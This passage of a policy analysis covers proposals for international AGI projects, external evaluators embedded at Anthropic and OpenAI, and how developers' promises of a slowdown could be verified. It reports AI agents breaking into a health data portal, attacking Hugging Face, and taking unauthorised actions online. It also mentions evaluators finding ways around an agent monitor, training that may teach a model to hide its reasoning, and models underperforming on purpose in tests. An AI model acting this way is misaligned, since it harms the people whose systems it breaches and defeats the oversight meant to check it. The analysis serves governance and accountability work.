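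Belfield considers giving each country a vote, or weighting votes by contribution, but expects the United States to reject any system in which it could be outvoted. The US government would therefore make the decisions. Allies would have a right to be consulted, and they could leave. The model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies got different levels of access depending on what they paid. (That programme is also notorious for delays and overspending.)

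The computing clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies. Staff might have to accept intrusive vetting and limits on foreign travel, and work in windowless rooms without personal phones. Belfield expects these conditions to slow research and put off recruits. The paper does not settle who would own the models. Members could use them over the internet, or licensed organisations in each country could receive the weights under monitoring.

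Belfield would have chipmakers sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else, but would not ban private frontier models outright. Private developers could join the partnership or use older chips. China would stay outside, though the partnership could share edited test results with China to reassure it.

Belfield ranks this design above a private or purely national project for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but below both for feasibility. The safety ranking seems generous, because allies without votes could restrain the US government only by threatening to leave, and that threat would weaken once the US had the chips and the models.

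#### Intelsat for AGI

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a project in which the allies would have real votes. It models the project on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications system.

The project would have nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because they are important to the chip industry. Forethought leaves out Taiwan as a founder, hoping that China will join later.

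| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

Votes would be allocated according to equity, but companies and individuals would have no votes. The United States could settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders.

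The founders' agreement is the more reliable check. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares were not counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. That would give it more than two-thirds of the votes on its own, but it would still have to persuade five other founders.

The project would own its models but hire one or more existing developers to build them. Half the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have a switch that could shut them down. If technically possible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and unlocking them would take six founders. These precautions are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project. They might not be enough, because a model must be decrypted to run, and soldiers inside a data centre might capture a working copy before anyone reached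 a switch.

Members would need permission for any training run outside the project that used more than 10²⁷ calculations. Non-members that kept to the same limit would get cheap access to models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off all AI-related trade with countries that broke the limit.

The profits would be a weak incentive at first. Half of the 10% set aside for countries in good standing would be split equally, and the other half by population. If the project were worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it went public, Kenya's share would be worth about $0.9 billion, or less than 1% of its annual output. Access to models and trade would probably persuade more governments.

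Forethought also wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. This would speed up AI, but it would give the project a lead it could use for pauses. If rivals outside the ban quadrupled their compute every year, they would need about 9.5 months to match a run three times larger than theirs and 20 months to match one ten times larger. Speeding up AI to gain this lead would be a mistake if the project's leaders later refused to pause.

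#### MAGIC

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a treaty that any country could join, ideally with the United States and China among its backers. MAGIC would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI. It would work in a single facility, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore, or in a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Its most sensitive systems would have no internet connection, and scientists who leaked secrets could go to prison.

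The proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them provably safe, building more capable models only if it succeeded. Members would share the benefits equally, beginning with narrow scientific tools, but the consortium would vet its research before releasing any of it, even to members.

Cloud companies would have to block every outside training run above a limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ calculations. That is low enough to outlaw even Switzerland's Apertus, which took about six times as many. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the limit to fall further as better methods get more out of the same compute. Members would also restrict sales of AI chips to countries that stayed outside. *Taking control* (2023) pairs MAGIC with a worldwide cap on compute so that MAGIC's researchers would not have to race anyone.

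Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rules or funding formula, and they deliberately set aside whether governments would agree to the ban. The lack of voting rules is a serious gap because somebody would have to decide whether a model was safe enough to justify building a stronger one, and the United States and China could easily disagree.

### CERN, Intelsat and the Baruch Plan

Supporters of these designs often argue from history. Two earlier projects succeeded, and one ambitious plan for nuclear energy failed.

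| | CERN | Intelsat | Baruch Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Members pay according to national income | Members invested according to their use of the system | Never settled |
| Control | One vote per country | Votes weighted by use, with 60.1% for the United States at first | A UN authority, with no veto over punishments |
| Negotiation | Under three years from formal talks to ratification | About two years for a temporary deal, then four for a permanent one | Deadlock after two years |
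| First result | An accelerator in 1957 | A satellite in 1965 | None |

European physicists proposed a joint laboratory in 1949, governments began formal talks in 1951, and CERN's convention took effect in 1954. CERN's members needed accelerators that none could easily afford alone. The rising cost of frontier AI creates the same incentive to pool money. But CERN's convention forbids military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, so members had few secrets to dispute. An AI project that published everything could make its most dangerous capabilities available to anyone, and Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of theft.

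Intelsat is a closer match because satellites had commercial and strategic value. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States shared control of a technology in which it already led. Under the 1964 deal, the United States kept a majority of the votes, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it needed support from other members holding 12.5% of the votes. After 60 days without agreement, 8.5% was enough for some of these decisions. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

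The Americans got a fast agreement by promising to renegotiate it. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped their vote at 40%. They accepted this because they wanted partners. A joint system would impress developing countries more than an American one, and it needed ground stations abroad.

That condition partly holds for AI, since the United States needs Dutch, Japanese and South Korean companies to make the most advanced chips. But armed forces built their own satellite systems, so Intelsat never asked governments to share their best military technology. With AI, the same model might both design medicines and attack power grids. Intelsat's monopoly also didn't bind countries outside it, and the Soviet Union set up a rival in 1971, though it stayed small.

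The Baruch Plan is the best precedent for an exclusive project. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations an international authority that would own or control every dangerous nuclear activity. The authority would send inspectors everywhere, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, refused to give up its veto and distrusted the inspections. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

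The plan failed because the country that was behind would have had to stop and open its laboratories while the leader kept its advantage. China would face much the same choice under MAGIC if the treaty let American developers keep their models until the inspections worked. A version that made American developers stop first would be fairer to China but harder to pass in Washington.

### Whether a new project could catch up

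If governments opened talks in January 2027 and agreed as quickly as Intelsat's founders did, they would sign a treaty in early 2029. If they then took two years to choose a site, secure power and build a data centre, and six months to train and test a model, the model would be ready in mid-2031. The swarms of AI agents that Amodei warned about in September 2026 could arrive well before governments signed the treaty.

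Leading computing clusters would also be far more expensive by 2031. Their cost has grown about 1.9-fold a year, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). At that rate it would grow 18-fold in four and a half years, so a project that budgeted for today's best cluster would open with one costing about 6% as much as the leader's.

Capabilities have grown faster than costs. At AISI's estimated rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, models would by mid-2031 complete cyber tasks nearly 3,000 times as long as today's. At half that rate, they would still complete tasks about 50 times as long. Trends are not reliable over that many years, but this one would have to slow enormously for a new project's 2027 plans to still be up to date by then.

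Governments could save time by building the data centre while they negotiated the treaty. Belfield suggests committing early to buy the next generation of chips. If the treaty and the data centre each took two years and fully overlapped, the project would have a model after two and a half years, when the leading cluster would cost five times as much as today. But members would be spending billions before they had agreed on the project's rules.

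#### Taking over existing developers

A quicker way is to start with developers already at the frontier. Intelsat did something similar. Comsat, the American company that managed the system, had ordered the first satellite before the member countries signed, so the satellite was in orbit within a year of the signing.

Buying OpenAI and Anthropic outright would cost more than $2.3 trillion at their 2026 valuations, far more than hiring them. If matching Anthropic's research costs $64 billion a year, and founders and later investors each pay for their share of the equity in Forethought's design, the United States would pay about $37 billion a year and the eight allies about $1.3 billion each on average. That is a low price for a vote on when to deploy the most capable models and the ability to turn them off, although the larger training runs Forethought wants would raise it.

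A hired developer would keep its staff and know-how, which would solve the timing problem but weaken the governments' control. Researchers who disliked the new rules could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Developers could also rush to finish their largest training runs before a ban took effect, so governments would probably need a temporary freeze during the talks. Nearly all the leading developers are American, so nobody could hire them for such a project if the US government objected.

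### What governments want

Chatham House sees little prospect of governments agreeing to a binding treaty at present. The United States has no incentive to limit its AI industry by treaty when it could regulate the industry at home. China can't accept rules that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. Countries that depend on American or Chinese models are less eager for strict rules because they worry about losing access. Governments also increasingly disagree about basic facts, and they can't easily agree on a limit without first agreeing on the danger. Chatham House thinks a durable system may emerge only after a crisis.

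The June order against Anthropic caused a smaller crisis in many of these countries. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, suggested that the order might be the start of a wider trend towards treating AI development as a security matter. Days after the order, at the G7 summit, Amodei and Hassabis called for an American-led coalition to shape international AI rules and standards, but their proposal did not include a joint developer. Canada said yes, according to the headline of Constantin's report.

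The largest initiative by middle powers, countries with some influence but no frontier developer to match the American or Chinese ones, came on 21 September. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders from Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and other countries, along with the president of the European Commission, asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries behind the call by the next day, with neither the United States nor China among them.

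In November six governments, led by France, went on to work directly with companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for testing frontier models and to publishing results that aren't sensitive. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google, Meta and SpaceXAI were not on the initial list. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the companies that signed also promised mechanisms for shutting models down, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement lacks effective enforcement.

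Some countries are also pooling computing power. TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026) reports that Canada is joining EuroHPC, Europe's network of public supercomputers. *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* (McLauchlan, 2026) describes the move as part of a broader technology partnership with the European Commission. Canada also has an AI alliance with Germany, which its AI minister promoted in September (Hogg, 2026, *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026) describes a preference for domestic capacity and coalitions on particular issues. No government has announced a joint developer that would compete at the frontier.

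### What a partial coalition could do

Abecassis and colleagues, who include Yoshua Bengio, want middle powers to develop frontier AI together. They argue that countries without frontier models must either depend on foreign ones or fall behind, and that a partnership could reach the frontier by pooling chips, data and researchers. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

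That figure makes the plan look easier than it is, because it includes people who have already moved to American companies and may not want to leave. The shortage of chips is a bigger problem. In October 2025 the G7 countries apart from the United States had about 79,000 advanced chips in known clusters, 7% of the American total. The EU planned to have five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, all five together would need about 1 gigawatt of power, half of what Anthropic had at the start of 2026.

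The partnership might reach the frontier anyway if its researchers found a much more efficient method. It would then be another competitor, and unless it was far more careful than the others, it could make AI more dangerous, judging by the race models. Abecassis and colleagues hope that its responsible practices would spread as developers competed for researchers. But Anthropic has tried to spread its own practices this way, and it has mostly succeeded with those that rivals could adopt with little sacrifice.

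A coalition could have more influence through what its members already control. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can't match the United States or China individually, but together can preserve some freedom of action. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea jointly threatened to withhold essential supplies, they could demand seats in an American-led project or limits on the largest training runs. The risk would be serious, because Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence. Forethought thinks the threats need not be very credible if the demands are modest, and recommends that allies form a coalition before approaching Washington.

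A joint safety institute would be a more modest use of the money. A single gigafactory would give the institute about a tenth of the compute Anthropic had at the start of 2026, enough for serious experiments on large open-weight models. It could try to build the guardrail that LawZero can't afford, and compare it with the monitors developers use now. Frontier developers could ignore the result, but a cheap guardrail that caught more harmful actions than their current monitors would save them money and embarrassment. The EU could also in time expect it of any company selling the riskiest models in Europe.

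## What makes a developer's promises believable

Much of a developer's influence depends on claims that outsiders can't easily check. A rival that would slow down if everyone else did must first believe that the others have slowed down. Officials judge whether a model is dangerous partly on evidence its developer chose to give them. If the public thinks warnings about AI are marketing, those warnings will put little pressure on anyone. Anthropic made its promises harder to believe in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, because people who had relied on that promise will trust the next one less.

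### Costly signals

A costly signal is an action that reveals a hidden quality because anyone without that quality would find the action too difficult or expensive. The economist Michael Spence gave the standard example in 1973. A degree can show employers that a worker is able, even if the courses taught nothing useful, as long as less able people find degrees harder to get. A Super Bowl advertisement about safety is expensive, but it doesn't show that a company is careful, because a careless company can buy one for the same price.

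Suppose a developer gains 10 points of goodwill from officials, customers and recruits if they believe its promises. Any developer that hosts external evaluators loses 3 points in staff time and leaked secrets. An insincere developer would also lose 20 points if exposed. The chance of exposure is 60% if the evaluators can publish freely, but only 20% if the developer can cut their report.

| What the developer does | Cost if sincere | Expected cost if insincere | Who gains by doing it |
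|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a public promise | 0 | 0 | Both |
| Hosts evaluators who publish freely | 3 | 15 | Only a sincere developer |
| Hosts evaluators but cuts their report | 3 | 7 | Both |

If half of all developers are sincere, a developer that makes a public promise still has only a 50% chance of being sincere. Hosting evaluators who publish freely raises that chance to 100%, but it returns to 50% if the developer can cut their report. So the value of hosting evaluators depends heavily on who controls what they publish.

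### Access for external evaluators

Amodei's offer of September 2026 went well beyond the usual test of a finished model. It promised ongoing, "employee-like" access, including to how Anthropic trains its models (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Apollo Research (2026), in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its point about timing is sound.

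#### At Anthropic

METR staff had been working at Anthropic since 12 August, a month before the offer, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's new access, named SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators, and mentioned early talks with Hugging Face. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff.

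Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to cut information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified.

Anthropic had a broader right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. That is a good reason if sincere, but an insincere company would give the same one. Without the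 removed evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than trusting Anthropic's.

METR's access also exposed a gap between Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

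#### At OpenAI

OpenAI took two months to act on Altman's promise to match the offer. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

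| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models and selected tests |
| What the developer can keep out of the report | Information in agreed categories; for the November assessment, any non-public information | Confidential information, and staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

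Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors because nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. He concludes, however, that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. Apollo can at least say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and explain how this limited its conclusions.

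The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging of these restrictions, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on internal models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's full findings, so a warning could still reach people with the power to stop a release, but the public and OpenAI's rivals would not see it.

Other companies have moved more slowly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have expressed general support for such access.

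#### Whether the evaluators are independent

Gyges argues that METR cannot act as a real check on Anthropic. Some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. METR disclosed these ties. It also disclosed that one member of its assessment team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR is also limited by its size. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, enough to pay for 16 hours of Anthropic's computing.

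METR's published criticisms suggest that these ties have not silenced it. Its dependence on developers' permission is a more serious problem, because an evaluator that expects to need access again has a reason to word its findings cautiously. Any company in an earlier study of several developers could have withdrawn partway through for any reason, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges. Two days before Amodei's offer, Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Mythos 5.1 before release.

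Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but bank examiners have a legal right of access, and a bank can't remove them. Charnock and colleagues suggest moving some way towards that model, with continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a way to take serious unresolved concerns to a government body.

### Promises kept and broken

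In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work on aligning AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Less than a year later the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to 20%, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. That summer Altman described the commitment as at least 20% for safety work across the whole company, which is much easier to meet because much ordinary product work can count as safety.

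Even the original promise would soon have covered only a small share of OpenAI's computing. If that computing tripled every year, as OpenAI's spending on it roughly has, a fifth of the 2023 amount would make up about 7% of the total after one year and less than 1% after three. OpenAI also did not say who would measure the share or what would count as alignment work, so an insincere company could have made the same promise at almost no risk.

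Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators was easier to check, and Anthropic has so far kept it. Amodei specified the kind of access, said it would begin immediately and did not make it depend on what rivals did. If Anthropic had broken the promise, METR could have said so. METR's assessment appeared less than two months later and led to headlines that were awkward for a company with a reputation for caution, such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), though investors considering its shares that month may have welcomed them.

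METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and capabilities, the kind of figure needed to verify OpenAI's 2023 pledge. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Outsiders therefore still have no independent way to tell whether Anthropic's spending on safety matches its stated priorities.

### Candour after failure

A developer that reports its own failures gives evidence to regulators, journalists and people who might sue. Full disclosure does more harm to a careless developer, which has more failures to report. Openness is therefore a fairly good sign that a developer is careful, as long as outsiders have some chance of catching a company that hides its failures.

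By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, but most had happened in May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one case an agent broke into an Australian health data portal in June, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A government that learns of a break-in three months late can do little to limit the damage.

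Some of these delays may reflect ignorance rather than concealment, because a company can't report what its monitors miss. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used until July to monitor its internal agents, and found several ways around it. But OpenAI also restricted the people it invited to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues write that the investigators had six days on site, and could neither question the model involved nor look directly at the infrastructure data.

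Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's disclosure in July, and reported three incidents on July 30. A month later, it volunteered much more in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had accidentally trained some models on their private reasoning, which may teach a model to hide its reasoning, and its staff had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks. Anthropic also admitted in a risk report that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons had not covered the platforms where about 50,000 people rated its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

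Anthropic was less forthcoming when somebody else chose the questions. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar wrote to Amodei about the incidents, and he received a reply two weeks later. In a second letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) called that reply insufficient because Anthropic had not released the logs he asked for or fully answered most of his questions, including how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year.

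The number of incidents a developer reports is a poor guide to how careful it is, because a developer with weak monitoring may find none. Regulators could encourage honesty by reducing penalties for developers that report their own incidents. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty, which gives aviation authorities information they would otherwise miss. AI developers have no comparable protection, and their disclosures this summer helped prompt investigations on both sides of the Atlantic. A similar rule for AI would have to exclude reckless conduct, or a developer could escape the consequences of a disaster by being the first to report it.

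### Checking a slowdown

Companies that agreed to slow down would need to discover cheating within weeks. The main methods would each miss something.

| Method | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on compute use | How much computing goes into training and research | Better methods; research recorded as something else |
| Inspection of data centres | How many chips a site has and how hard they are working | What the chips are computing; chips rented elsewhere |
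| Staff whistleblowing | Secret projects and false reports | Projects that few people know about; gradual breaches |
| Capability tests | Whether models are really improving more slowly | Models the developer doesn't submit; deliberate underperformance |

METR's assessment of Anthropic illustrates the weakness of compute reports. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration, and guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic could therefore have kept to a limit on the growth of its training compute and still doubled its pace.

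Inspectors in a data centre would struggle to tell from electricity use alone whether a developer had kept a promise to cut its research. Suppose a developer uses 30% of its computing to serve customers and 70% for research, and promises to halve the research. If it keeps the promise while its customers double their usage, its chips will be 95% as busy as before. If it breaks the promise and customer usage stays the same, they will be 100% as busy. Inspectors would therefore also need billing records, which they could compare with those of the cloud companies that rent out the chips, though some of those companies own shares in the developers.

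Capability tests measure what people care about, but not precisely. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If Anthropic had promised to slow down by a fifth, a test like this could not have shown whether it kept the promise.

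Employees might notice a broken promise that monitoring instruments missed. California's SB 53 protects some of them if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, but a broken promise to slow down may be neither. Until 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take back shares that departing staff had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped those terms after they became public. Whistleblowing may also become less reliable as AI does more of the research, because fewer people will need to know what a project is for.

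These methods would work much better together, since a developer that cheated would have to deceive the inspectors, the accountants and its own staff. Evaluators with an employee's access could combine all four, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that such evaluators might one day check promises about pace. But a ban on very large training runs would be much easier to verify than a promise to work 20% more slowly, because a secret run of that size would need a great many chips for months, while a team working slightly too fast would look like any other.

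### The charge of self-interest

Berkowitz reported that on the day Amodei published his essay on pacing, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused him of wanting to stop open source and "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". A developer's warning that its product is dangerous also advertises how powerful the product is, and may lead to rules that hurt the developer's competitors most.

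Anthropic's own requests partly support this charge. The same day, its policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and a law letting the government block models that prove unsafe. China makes the best open-weight models, so a chip ban would weaken an important group of competitors. A power to block models would also be harder on developers that publish their weights, because nobody can recall a published model, whereas Anthropic sells access over the internet and can withdraw a model within hours.

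Amodei co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, long before he had a company to promote, so he probably didn't invent his concern about safety to sell Claude, though he could still be using it that way now. The fact that people with no stake in Anthropic's success share his fears is stronger evidence. Yoshua Bengio runs a non-profit, and Jacob Coxon gave up shares when he left Anthropic. Musk's endorsement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic rents data centre capacity from him.

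A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. Tobacco companies had an interest in denying that smoking was harmful, and makers of nicotine gum had an interest in saying it was, so the question had to be settled by studying smokers. For AI, findings from METR or the AI Security Institute should likewise carry more weight than a chief executive's essay.

The charge of self-interest is weak against Anthropic's six-week delay and its admission of evaluators, because Anthropic bears most of the burden of both. The charge is much stronger against the chip ban, which would burden Anthropic little. The ban may still be a good idea, but its supporters need to justify it with evidence from people who don't compete with Chinese developers.

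### Whether a public body would be more believable

A government agency may have reasons to mislead people or say nothing, even though it has no models to sell or share price to protect.

The American testing scheme shows how secrecy can weaken a public body's credibility. Its standard for dangerous models is classified, and the Federation of American Scientists says the government has published no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to those models. An excluded company could not tell whether it had failed a security check or been left out because of the politicians it supported.

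Military interests create a further conflict. The NSA defends American networks but also breaks into foreign ones. It reportedly kept a flaw in Windows secret for more than five years so that it could use it for spying. Then someone stole the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it, and in 2017 other attackers used it to disrupt British hospitals. If the agency found that a model was exceptionally good at hacking, it might want to keep the model for its own use as well as warn people about it. The Chinese government would have little reason to believe an NSA announcement that American developers had slowed down.

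A new government can also drop its predecessor's policies, as Trump did with Biden's AI safety order. But private developers' promises are not obviously more durable. Anthropic's promise to pause unilaterally lasted 29 months, less than one presidential term.

Britain's AI Security Institute has some advantages over the NSA. Evaluation is its main job, and it has admitted its own mistakes. In August it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests, after staff deliberately connected the model. But it can test only what developers let it test. Its findings would be easier to trust if it had a legal right to see models, a duty to publish, and a director whom ministers could not easily dismiss.

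Such an institute could convince the British public, and perhaps American developers, but probably not Beijing. In a slowdown that included China, each side would need to verify for itself that the other was complying. The United States and the Soviet Union did this under a 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.
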